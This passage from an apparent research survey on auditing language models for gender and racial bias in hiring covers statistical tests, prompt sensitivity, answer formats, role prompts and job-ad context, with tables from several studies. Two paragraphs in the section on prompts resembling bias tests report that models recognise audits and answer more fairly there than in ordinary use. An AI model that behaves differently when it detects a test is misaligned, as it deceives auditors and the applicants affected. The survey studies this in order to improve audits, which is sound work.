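The correct test of whether a prompt change alters the gap between groups is the interaction term between group and prompt, or equivalently the average change in the gap over pairs. A common mistake is to test the gap under each prompt separately and compare which gaps are significant. In the Japanese study, Llama 3.3's standardised gap was not significant without an instruction to ignore gender (0.072) but was significant with it (0.125). The change of 0.053 has a 95% interval from about −0.06 to +0.17 if the two estimates are independent, so the data don't show that the instruction increased the gap.

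Running many tests makes false positives more likely. An evaluator who tries four new prompts on five models and compares three pairs of groups runs 60 tests. If no prompt has an effect, about three tests will still be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one is about 95% if the tests are independent. Two standard corrections are Holm's, which limits the chance of any false positive, and Benjamini and Hochberg's, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to all the comparisons it runs, so a user can't correct for only the ones they choose to report. It also helps to name the main comparison before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

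A result that isn't significant may mean only that the test was too small. To conclude that a prompt makes no meaningful difference, the evaluator needs to set the smallest change that would matter in advance and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Vohra and Ravikiran used this approach for group gaps in rankings, with a limit of 0.067 positions. In hiring, they could exclude a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and medical triage, they could exclude only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232, so those two tests were inconclusive.

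They also added artificial disparities to test whether their method could detect them. It estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Comparing two samples collected under the same prompt checks for false positives, because the true change in the gap is zero.

Refusals can distort the comparison because they rarely happen at random. GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in the Japanese study when a placeholder replaced the applicant's name. If a new prompt leads a model to refuse to score some women, mainly the weaker applicants, women's average score rises even though no woman received a higher score. The evaluator should report refusals by group and prompt, and calculate how far they could move the result. For example, if the women who were scored average 74 out of 100 but 2% of women have no score, the average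 for all women could be anywhere from 72.5 to 74.5.

Replies that the software can't read cause the same problem. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. Under a rigid scoring rule, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another LLM judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point, so most of the apparent effect of wording came from the rigid scoring rule.

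### Prompt-sensitivity indices

Several researchers have proposed a single number for how strongly a model reacts to wording. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, start from a set of prompts with the same meaning and collect the model's reply to each. They then calculate how much the probability of each reply changes when another prompt from the set replaces the original:

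index = average over all ordered pairs of prompts i and j of |log(P(reply j given prompt i) / P(reply j given prompt j))| / length of reply j

Suppose a model gives the score "75" with a probability of 40% under one prompt and 20% under a paraphrase. It gives "70" with a probability of 25% under the first prompt and 50% under the paraphrase. Each probability differs by a factor of two, so if each score counts as one unit of text, the index is log 2, or about 0.69. A model that ignored the wording would have an index of 0.

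Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the index for eight small open models, varying the prompts with spelling errors, new templates and paraphrases. On multiple-choice questions, changing the template had by far the largest effect. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the index was 1.05 for template changes and 0.13 for paraphrases. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had a larger effect than changing the template, with an index of 0.41 compared with 0.15. Including one worked example in the multiple-choice prompt nearly always lowered the index, but larger models did not reliably have lower values. Calculating the index requires access to the probabilities of complete replies.

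*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses another measure, which compares how models combine parts of the input across five templates. In tests of 50 open models, it largely agreed with a simpler measure, the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer under every template. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews several more measures.

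None of these indices measures fairness between groups, because they count any change in a model's replies, whether or not it affects one group more than another. An index can help an evaluator decide how many paraphrases to use, but measuring how a prompt change affects the gap between groups still requires matched pairs.

### When a prompt resembles a bias test

Wording can also affect a test's results by making the prompt look like a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss varied whether a prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction, both separately and together. The table shows one of their four tasks, with "long hair" as the example.

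| | Gender not mentioned | Gender mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear "long hair" is | The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear "long hair" is |
| Instruction | What word immediately comes to mind when you hear "long hair"? | What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind when you hear "long hair"? |

The other tasks were completing a description, choosing a word from a list and choosing a sentence. Some of these tasks make no sense without an instruction, so they didn't have all four versions. The researchers tested six open models, all now several generations old: Phi-3-small, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B, and Qwen2.5 in two sizes. They recorded how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they" for a person with a given physical attribute.

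The measure of change is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three pronouns' shares. If "he" falls from 60% to 30% and "they" rises from 10% to 40%, the shift is 0.3. The average was near 0.5 for most models, so about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect, around 0.6, than adding an instruction. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose shares changed little when gender was mentioned. In a separate analysis of direction, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely in all six models, while the results for "she" varied.

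Gao and Kreiss also made small edits to two earlier bias tests. In one, they put the words "Gender Bias Test:" before each question and ran four sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model on two sets of questions. All eight bias scores moved towards zero, and the two for Flan-T5-large became negative, going from 0.42 to −0.10 and from 0.35 to −0.14. In the other test, they asked four models to infer the person's gender while completing a description, and bias scores fell in all four.

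These experiments measure pronoun choice, not scores given to applicants, and a model that uses "they" more often may still rate men and women differently. Each version of each task had only one wording. In the published multiple-choice templates, the version that mentions gender includes "they" as an answer option, while the other version has "she" instead, so this difference may cause part of the shift in that task.

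The researchers are concerned that models have learned from published fairness tests how to answer similar questions. A model could then appear fair in an audit but behave differently in ordinary use. This could happen even if the model is unaware of the test, because it only needs to have learned that certain wordings tend to go with certain answers. An anti-bias instruction may have a similar effect because it also mentions gender or race. That doesn't undermine the test if the prompt for real applicants will include the same instruction, but cues that appear only in the test can make its result misleading.

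Showing a model several versions of one application side by side is a cue that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of these comparisons, the models said they were fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. The models also ranked the candidates equally in all of these comparisons, even when the versions differed only in a hobby. When the candidates' qualifications varied as well, the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time.

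## Rewording the prompt and changing the answer format

An employer may reword a scoring prompt for clarity without changing the criteria, the scale or the answer format. Other edits change the kind of answer the model gives, for example from a score to a choice between two applicants. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) points out that audits of résumé scoring tend to use a single condition, so few studies test either kind of edit. In existing tests, rewording mostly left the same groups ahead, while a new answer format sometimes changed which group was ahead.

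### Edits meant to be neutral

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two templates that ask a model to pick the better of two answers. One began "You are an impartial judge", while the other began "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged the same ten pairs 20 times with each template. In 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair, the most frequent verdict changed with the template.

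Some of these changes are due to chance. Even when the template stayed the same, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. Yagubyan estimates that the majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 runs 97% of the time. Two sets of 20 runs under the same template would therefore disagree in about 6% of cases, or roughly one in 20, which leaves about four changes attributable to the template.

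The sample is small. Five of the 20 verdicts changed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%, and the interval would be wider if it allowed for both models judging the same ten pairs. The templates also differed in more than wording, because only one gave step-by-step instructions. Yagubyan deliberately used answers of similar quality, which scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so verdicts were easy to change. The test shows that a new template can change close verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the changes would favour any group, because it involved no demographic groups.

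In *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues measured group gaps under different wordings of their prompt for scoring teaching applicants. They had GPT-4 produce four paraphrases by translating the prompt into a foreign language and back into English, which changed "teacher" to "educator" and "fit" to "suitability", for instance. GPT-3.5 then rated the matched applications under each paraphrase. Women still scored higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants still generally scored higher than White applicants. The gaps varied only slightly more than estimation error alone would produce.

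The pattern also held when the researchers told the model to follow the anti-discrimination guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces job discrimination law. It held again when they replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. A further analysis that accounted for the effect of each name found largely the same gaps.

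This is better evidence about fairness than the two-template test, but Gaebler and colleagues ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, whose gaps were about average among the models they studied. They also compared only gaps, not average ratings, so their checks would not show whether a paraphrase made the model stricter with everyone. They designed their experiments to detect gaps of 0.1 points on the five-point scale. A change in a gap is harder to detect than the gap itself, so they could have missed a paraphrase that changed a gap by slightly more than 0.1 points.

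*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested the effect of a single prompt sentence on newer models. The researchers wrote a résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of it, five for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. The versions had the same qualifications and no names, but signalled ethnicity and gender through languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. The scoring prompt told the model to "Use the full range and be precise", which could have turned tiny differences into visible ones, so the researchers re-ran the experiment on four models without that sentence, and again with "Identical candidates should receive identical scores" in its place.

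A group's top-score rate is how often its résumés got the highest score the model gave for that job. The table shows this rate averaged over the eight groups. A model that scored only qualifications would reach 100%.

| Model | Original prompt | Sentence removed | Sentence replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 59.3% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.5% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 67.2% | 74.5% | 72.6% |
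| Qwen3 8B | 11.1% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

The replacement sentence did little to make the scores identical. The model scored each résumé in a separate request, so it could not compare candidates.

The disparity, meaning the best group's top-score rate minus the worst group's, also barely changed on average. It was 6.7 percentage points under the original prompt, 6.4 with the sentence removed and 6.1 with the sentence replaced. It changed more in some individual models. With the replacement sentence, it rose from 3.6 to 6.8 points in Qwen3 8B and fell from 8.5 to 7.4 in Mistral Small. Since the average fell, the disparities in the other two models must have dropped by a total of 4 to 5 points.

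The top of the group ranking changed less between prompts than the bottom. A Chinese or Caucasian group did best in all eight runs with the new wordings, and a Malay or Indian group did worst in seven. But in three of the four models, a different group came last under each of the three prompts. For GPT-5 mini, the last group was Caucasian women under the original prompt, Caucasian men with the sentence removed, and Malay men with the sentence replaced.

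The researchers also correlated the eight groups' mean scores under the new wordings with those under the original. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.98. A high correlation means that the groups keep their relative positions, but the average and the size of the gaps between groups can still change. If a prompt lowered every group's mean by 10 points, or doubled every gap, the correlation would still be 1.

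Only one of these edits, the anti-discrimination guideline, mentioned bias. Hida and colleagues tested twelve sentences against stereotypes and found that their effects were very different, so a result that holds across four ordinary paraphrases can't be used to predict the effect of a fifth prompt that mentions stereotypes.

### Scores, yes-or-no answers, choices and rankings

The same applicants can look more or less equally treated depending on the form of the answer. The table compares four common formats.

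| Answer format | Can the average move? | Where a small preference for one group appears |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Yes | In the group means, unless rounding hides it |
| Yes or no | Yes | Among applicants the model nearly accepts or nearly rejects |
| Choice between two, no ties | No, one of the two always wins | In close pairs |
| Ranking of four, no ties | No, the average position is always 2.5 | Among applicants of similar quality |

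You can't tell from choices or rankings whether a new prompt has made the model stricter, because someone always comes first however strict the model is. But choices and rankings can make a tiny preference visible.

Suppose a model's scores for the billing clerk job have a standard deviation of 10 points between applicants, and repeated scores for the same application have a standard deviation of 1 point. A female name adds 0.5 points. When the model scores applicants separately, this is a standardised gap of 0.05, which a small audit would miss. Now suppose the model picks between two applicants as if it were comparing two such scores. If the applications are identical apart from the name, the woman wins 64% of the time. If they come from two randomly chosen applicants, she wins only 51% of the time, because the difference in quality usually outweighs the name.

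Ranking identical résumés is therefore a sensitive way to detect a preference, but it exaggerates how often that preference would decide between real applicants.

*Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, a student poster from Texas A&M University, found demographic gaps when models ranked candidates against each other but almost none when they scored each résumé separately. Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues gave identical résumés names that signalled a White man, a White woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and tested models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Phi families. In the rankings, White women came first in 40% of trials, against 25% expected by chance, and Black men came last in 34.7%. On average, Black candidates ranked 0.28 positions lower than White candidates, and men ranked 0.32 positions lower than women. When the models scored each résumé separately,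 all the differences were below 1 point out of 100, with standardised gaps under 0.02.

The groups ranked in the same order across eight prompt styles. A prompt asking for "blind evaluation" gave the smallest spread but did not remove it. The order did depend on the model, since GPT ranked Black men above White women. The poster gives few details of its method, so these figures deserve little weight on their own. They also conflict with the tests by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which recent models ranked side-by-side versions of one application equally.

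*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* found a similar contrast in one model, Gemini 2.0. Arabic-sounding and feminine-sounding names had more weight, relative to other features, when the model ranked candidates than when it scored them from 0 to 10. The researchers suggest that such details hardly affect the score of a candidate judged alone but help the model separate candidates who are otherwise similar. They left a full test of this explanation to later work. Relative weights don't show how many candidates would have changed position because of their names.

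In Yagubyan's data, which again do not include demographic groups, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini usually named a winner even though their own scores gave little basis for choosing one. When each model scored the competing answers separately, the average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Setting the temperature to zero made the verdicts more consistent but did not give them a stronger basis, and 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still differed from the majority.

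Yes-or-no answers can hide a model's preference or magnify it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 62% for Laura Bennett and 55% for Daniel Bennett. At temperature zero, the model always outputs the more likely answer, so both get an interview. If the software samples answers from these probabilities, Laura gets an interview 7 percentage points more often than Daniel. If the probabilities were 52% and 48%, temperature zero would turn a 4-point difference into an interview for Laura and a rejection for Daniel.

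Gao and colleagues audited fourteen models at temperature zero, so the gaps they found come entirely from applicants whose answer changed with the name. They also switched off the GPT-5 models' optional hidden reasoning before answering. An employer who leaves it on could get different gaps, but the study used one format throughout, so it can't show how large the difference would be.

### Asking for reasons

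Employers often ask a model to justify its answer, either to improve the decision or to let a person check it. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested whether asking for a justification also reduces gender bias. The researchers used 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields. In one experiment, each résumé appeared under 25 male and 25 female names. In the other, each résumé appeared under 25 gender-neutral names, and each name was shown once with "she/her", once with "he/him" and once with "they/them".

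The models answered three questions in separate requests: how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire the candidate given limited places, and what annual pay to offer. The researchers asked each question under four prompts. The first, a baseline, told the model to hire the most qualified candidates. The second added a request for a reason. The third instead added a sentence telling the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. The fourth had both additions.

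The models were three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, all from 2023 or early 2024. Because of GPT-4's cost, only the pronoun experiment included it. Asking for reasons mainly made the models hire fewer people.

| Effect of asking for a reason on hiring | Male and female names | Neutral names with pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Without the diversity sentence | −15% | −26% |
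| With the diversity sentence | −40% | −34% |

These are relative decreases, so if a model hired 80% of candidates, a 15% decrease would lower that to 68% and a 40% decrease would lower it to 48%. The study did not test what causes the decreases. One possible explanation is that when a model writes its reasons first, the candidate's weaknesses become part of the text it bases its decision on.

Neither the request for reasons nor the diversity sentence reduced bias consistently. Across all models and prompts, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. The two additions helped most with pay, where the bias mostly favoured men, but not in every model. The largest pay gap in any field occurred with the diversity sentence, when Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all fields, the pay gap was under 3 cents.

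The study's measure of bias makes the comparison between prompts hard to interpret. This measure is 1 minus the p-value from a test of whether two groups' answers differ, averaged over pairs of groups. A p-value depends on the number of answers and the hiring rate as well as on the gap between groups. In the table, women's hiring rate is always 2 percentage points higher than men's.

| Women hired | Men hired | Answers per gender | p-value | Bias measure |
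|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 500 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 51% | 49% | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 51% | 49% | 30,000 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 91% | 89% | 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The experiment with male and female names had 3,000 answers per gender for each question and prompt. With that many answers, if asking for reasons lowered the hiring rate from 90% to 50% and the gap between genders stayed at 2 percentage points, the bias measure would fall from 0.99 to 0.88. That fall would look like an improvement in fairness, although only the average hiring rate had changed.

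The bias measure can also understate a large change, because it can't exceed 1. When GPT-3.5 made hiring decisions about candidates with male and female names, the p-value was 0.012 under the baseline prompt and below 10⁻²⁰ with the diversity sentence. Since the number of answers was the same, the gap must have grown from about 2.5 to about 9.5 standard errors, but the bias measure rose only from 0.99 to 1.00. For Gemini, the same test found no significant gap under any of the four prompts.

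When the model refused a request or answered in an unreadable form, the researchers also repeated the request until they got a usable reply. The results therefore would not show whether one prompt led to more refusals for some candidates than for others.

Newer models respond no more consistently to a request for reasons. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without asking them to write two or three sentences of explanation before answering. When the models scored résumés separately, the average disparity rose from 0.063 to 0.072, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The disparity grew in ten models and shrank in eight. When the models compared two résumés, the average disparity rose from 0.065 to 0.072, with increases in nine models and decreases in nine.

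When the models had to explain their scores, the average top-score rate fell from about 30% to 24%, so the scores of equally qualified résumés were further apart. However, the rate fell in only half of the models.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the opposite change on GPT-3.5 by removing the summary of strengths and weaknesses that the model wrote before its ratings, and the gaps changed only modestly. An employer may still want written reasons so that rejected applicants can challenge a decision. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* cites earlier work showing that a model's explanation can justify a biased decision without revealing its cause.

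### When the average moves and the group order holds

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found a very large change in the level of rejection but a stable disadvantage for one group. They compared ten open models before and after post-training. In the main experiment, a model chose which of two applicants to interview. As a check, they repeated the whole experiment with a prompt that asked the model to rate one applicant from 1 to 10.

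Post-training disadvantaged older applicants in both formats. Compared with applicants under 35, those over 45 lost 3.6 percentage points in their chance of an interview and 0.075 points in their rating. These figures have different units, so they don't show which format produced the larger effect.

Bone and colleagues also measured systemic exclusion, the share of applicants that at least nine of the ten models would reject. In the two-applicant format, the rate after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age. In the rating format, it ranged from 47% to 55%. Older applicants had higher rates in both formats.

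The exclusion rates probably differ in level because a choice between two applicants forces each model to accept one of them. With ratings, all ten models can give the same applicant a low score, and the exclusion rate then depends on which ratings count as a rejection. How much the formats differ in fairness also depends on the measure. The gap between the most and least excluded groups was similar, at 9.5 percentage points with choices and 8 with ratings. But the most excluded group's rate was 1.8 times the least excluded group's with choices and only 1.2 times with ratings.

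In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, changing the answer format reversed the order of some groups. When 18 models scored résumés separately, those signalling men ranked above those signalling women in all four ethnic groups. When the models compared each résumé with a neutral version that had no personal details, men still ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but below them among Malay and Indian candidates. Chinese men ranked highest in both formats, while Malay women ranked lowest in the scores and Indian candidates lowest in the comparisons.

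The average disparity was almost the same for scores (0.063) and comparisons (0.065), so it would not have revealed these reversals. The averages also show that comparisons don't always produce wider gaps than scores. In this experiment the models could declare a tie, so they didn't have to pick a winner between equal candidates. The two figures also measure different outcomes, top scores and wins, so their similarity is only limited evidence that the two formats produce equal gaps.

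Groups that are close together can also swap places by chance. Suppose one group's true advantage is 1 point under both prompts, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. Each estimate has a 16% chance of putting the wrong group ahead, so the two prompts will put different groups ahead 27% of the time. If the true advantage is 3 points, this will happen less than 1% of the time. This may be why the group in last place kept changing when the researchers edited one sentence of the Singapore prompt, while the leading groups were more stable.

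To check whether a rewording has changed the order of the groups, an evaluator should look at the signed gap between each pair of groups, with its confidence interval, rather than at a list of ranks. After changing the answer format, the evaluator needs to run a new audit using the format real applicants will face.

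## Setting the evaluator's role and the context of the decision

Scoring prompts in real use often include context as well as criteria and a scale. They may give the model a role, describe the employer, include the job advertisement and limit how many applicants can succeed. Each of these can change what the model treats as relevant. If the billing clerk prompt begins "You are a senior HR expert", Laura Bennett's formal certificate may count for more. An advertisement asking for "a decisive self-starter" adds a criterion that her application doesn't address. A rule that only one applicant in ten gets an interview can turn a minor weakness, such as only two years of experience, into a reason for rejection.

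These additions can change the gap between groups even though none of them mentions gender or race, if the model applies them differently depending on the name. For example, it might treat the same experience as decisive under a man's name but not under a woman's.

### A regular recruiter or a senior HR expert

Keita and colleagues tested two roles on 2,484 public résumés. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) estimated an annual salary for every version.

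The "regular recruiter" had 4 to 10 years of experience, often relied on intuition under time pressure and had no formal training in reducing bias. The "senior HR expert" had 10 to 25 years of experience, used standardised frameworks and had training in ethics or fairness. The researchers also told the model to base its estimate on either the entire profile, the name only, or the name and pronouns, but gave it the complete résumé every time.

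Under the entire-profile instruction, the male versions had higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The table shows the gap (men minus women), first for the regular recruiter and then for the senior expert. An asterisk marks a significant change between the roles. The second column shows how the senior role changed the average salary under the same instruction.

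| Model | Average shift | Gap, entire profile | Gap, name only | Gap, name and pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +$2,930 | $1,130 → $829* | $2,297 → $2,119 | $1,827 → $1,767 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −$310 | $899 → $756 | $1,774 → $1,523* | $1,825 → $1,438* |
| DeepSeek | +$3,970 | $1,924 → $1,763 | $3,486 → $2,597* | $3,685 → $2,675* |
| Llama | +$6,960 | $2,082 → $2,715 | $1,009 → $1,856* | $362 → $1,276* |
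| Mistral | −$9,310 | $2,088 → $2,301 | $4,846 → $4,339* | $4,734 → $4,168* |

The role changed the average salary more than the gap. In every model except GPT-4o-mini, the senior role changed the average salary by 3.6% to 9.4%, raising it in three models and lowering it in Mistral. Seven of the nine significant gap changes narrowed the gap and two widened it, by $250 to $1,004. Under the entire-profile instruction, which is closest to how an employer would use the model, only GPT-3.5's gap changed significantly.

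Some of these differences come from how the researchers ran the experiment. Llama's senior-role estimates for White and Native American applicants came from a second run, where the median salary was $66,200, compared with $108,000 for the other four groups. The senior role changed Llama's gap by −$257 (not significant) among those four groups and by +$2,838 among the two from the second run. The apparent widening under the entire-profile instruction therefore comes from the second run. About 43% of Mistral's senior-role salaries also came from a second run, so the $9,310 drop may not be due to the role alone.

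The two role descriptions differ in experience, method and training, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

Earlier research also found no reliable benefit from giving the model a more elaborate role. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, studied the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse candidate makes a similar but better one more likely to be chosen. Suppose one nurse has three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, while another has the reverse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually became more likely to choose the first nurse when a third was added with two years and five, even though the third nurse is worse than the first on both measures and so should not affect the choice.

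The researchers tried four role descriptions. The shortest was "You are an expert recruiter", and the longest asked for a meticulous evaluation free from subjective biases. The size of the effect did not differ significantly among the four descriptions. A long warning explaining the effect and how to avoid it did not significantly reduce it either. With GPT-4, the warning weakened or reversed the effect for some jobs and slightly strengthened it for others. The tests covered only six jobs, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

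The attraction effect can contribute to a gap between groups. In GPT-3.5, the worse candidate helped the better one only when both had the same gender. The other applicants in a prompt are therefore part of its context too.

### Telling the model to look only at the name

Instructing the model to use only the name, rather than the entire profile, widened the salary gap by $768 to $2,784 in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. Llama was the exception in both roles, although the difference was significant only for the regular recruiter. Adding pronouns to the instruction made little difference in most models.

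An employer is unlikely to ask for a salary based on a name. Keita and colleagues treat this instruction as a stress test because it may encourage the model to rely on gender. The result is still relevant to prompts that tell a model to focus on one part of an application, because the model can still use the rest of the text in the prompt.

### Names and descriptors

The male and female versions also differed in descriptors, such as "analytical" for men and "caring" for women. To separate the effect of these words from that of the name line (name, title and pronouns), the researchers also made crossed versions of 300 of the résumés, with a male name line and female descriptors or the reverse.

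The table shows how much a male name line and male descriptors each raised the salary estimate when the other part stayed the same. The two effects add up to the full gap.

| Model | Name line, regular recruiter | Descriptors, regular recruiter | Name line, senior expert | Descriptors, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | −0.19% (not significant) | +1.49% |
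| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (not significant) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (not significant) | +2.85% |

Male descriptors raised the estimate in all eight cases, and a male name line raised it significantly in four. In those four cases, the name line accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap.

The senior role may have reduced the effect of the name line in DeepSeek and Mistral, but the descriptor effect grew in both models. In Llama, the full gap was 3.67% in both roles, but the name line accounted for more of it in the senior role. These comparisons are tentative because the researchers did not report a direct test of the difference between the roles.

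Some of the descriptor effect may not be bias. Some male versions mentioned experience as a "senior manager" or "board committee chair", while some female versions had "team lead" or "people manager". A higher estimate for a board committee chair could reasonably reflect seniority. In the main experiment, the researchers also compared pairs in which both versions had "business leader". The male version had the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role, but the difference was significant in only six. These pairs still differed in their names and other descriptors.

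### The wording of the job advertisement

The job advertisement can introduce similar language into the prompt. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The researchers wrote some advertisements in an agentic style, with words such as "competitive", and others in a communal style, with words such as "collaborative". A second set of advertisements used either inclusive language or coded-exclusion language, such as "seamless cultural fit".

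| Advertisement | Average scores | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Women 6.72, men 6.85 | −0.13 (women minus men) |
| Communal | Women 7.53, men 7.11 | +0.42 (women minus men) |
| Inclusive | Black 8.45, White 7.16 | +1.29 (Black minus White) |
| Coded exclusion | Black 6.25, White 6.16 | +0.09 (Black minus White) |

Switching from agentic to communal wording raised the average score by about 0.54 points and moved the gender gap by about 0.55 points in women's favour. The researchers tested the change in scores separately for each gender and found it significant only for women. They did not test whether the change in the gap was significant.

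The agentic and communal advertisements also described different kinds of jobs, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator. The wording still had a significant effect on women's scores when the researchers showed the models only the description, but the job titles alone had no significant effect. The difference for women also disappeared when the models played a job seeker rating their own interest, with averages of 8.35 for agentic advertisements and 8.47 for communal ones.

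Coded-exclusion language lowered Black candidates' scores by 2.20 points and White candidates' by 1.00, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty for non-White candidates. But Black candidates had started well ahead, so the larger drop nearly closed the gap between the groups. Comparing the drops makes coded-exclusion language seem less fair, while comparing the gaps under each wording makes inclusive language seem less fair. These figures are averages across models, and the models differed. With coded-exclusion language, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones.

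The prompt stated the candidate's gender or race outright and gave no qualifications, so the models had little other information. The task was also to match a job to a person, not to screen applicants. The effects may be smaller when a model has a full résumé to assess.

### Adding a company and a selectivity rule

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added context to a hiring prompt in steps. They used up to 120 real IT résumés, each with names and pronouns signalling a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

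1. In the simple setting, the model answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview.
2. The researchers added that the job was at Meta, with its locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.
3. They kept the Meta details and asked for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer.
4. They added a selectivity rule, which told the model that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and to accept only candidates in about the top 10%.

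The table shows the race gap in percentage points, Black minus White, with the overall acceptance rate in brackets. Figures are averages over the four instructions, calculated from the rates in the study's appendix. The Claude results are from Claude Sonnet 4 in the first two rows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last two, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the selectivity rule.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
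|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | +1.1 (84%) | +0.5 (80%) | +1.1 (75%) |
| With Meta details | +8.9 (68%) | +8.4 (49%) | +6.6 (59%) |
| With Meta details and reasoning | +2.7 (84%) | +0.2 (87%) | +3.8 (80%) |
| With Meta details, reasoning and selectivity rule | +7.7 (62%) | +7.2 (47%) | +4.6 (20%) |

The largest average gap was in an open model, Mistral Small 24B, where the Meta details raised the gap from 2.0 to 11.6 points. In Gemma 3 12B, it rose from −0.7 to +10.3. The gap changed less in two other open models, reaching 3.9 points in Gemma 3 27B and 2.1 in Gemma 2 27B.

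Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. GPT-4o was already biased in the simple setting, where it accepted women 3.8 percentage points more often than men. The gap reached 7.8 points under the selectivity rule.

Karvonen and Marks report that asking for reasoning removed the race gap until they added the selectivity rule. That fits Gemini's results, but GPT-4o still had a gap of 3.8 points. Their margins of error are also probably too narrow, because they calculated them as if results from the four instructions were independent, even though they come from the same résumés.

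The researchers thought Meta's language about diversity might explain the direction of the gaps. They deleted the final part of the culture text, which contained most of that language, and found gaps of similar size. Some related phrases remained, including "Serve everyone". Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps favouring Black and female candidates, but those texts also welcomed different backgrounds or views. The experiment therefore can't rule out that such language contributes. It also doesn't show whether the company's name, its location, its values or simply the longer prompt caused the gap. Testing each addition separately would help identify the cause, as would a control with an equally long text on an unrelated subject.

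### The four anti-bias instructions separately

The study's main figures are averages over four instructions that differ considerably. The first is a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second is an emphatic warning against discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups. The third is a request to look for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements that might exclude some groups. The fourth is a long statement of the principle that decisions should be based on evidence relevant to the job. The table shows the race gap under each instruction when the prompt included the Meta details and the model was asked only for a yes or no.

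| Model | Legal reminder | Emphatic warning | Hidden assumptions | Statement of principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.3 | +7.1 | +7.5 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +6.2 | +10.8 | +5.4 | +11.3 |
| GPT-4o | +1.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +8.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +3.5 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +2.8 |
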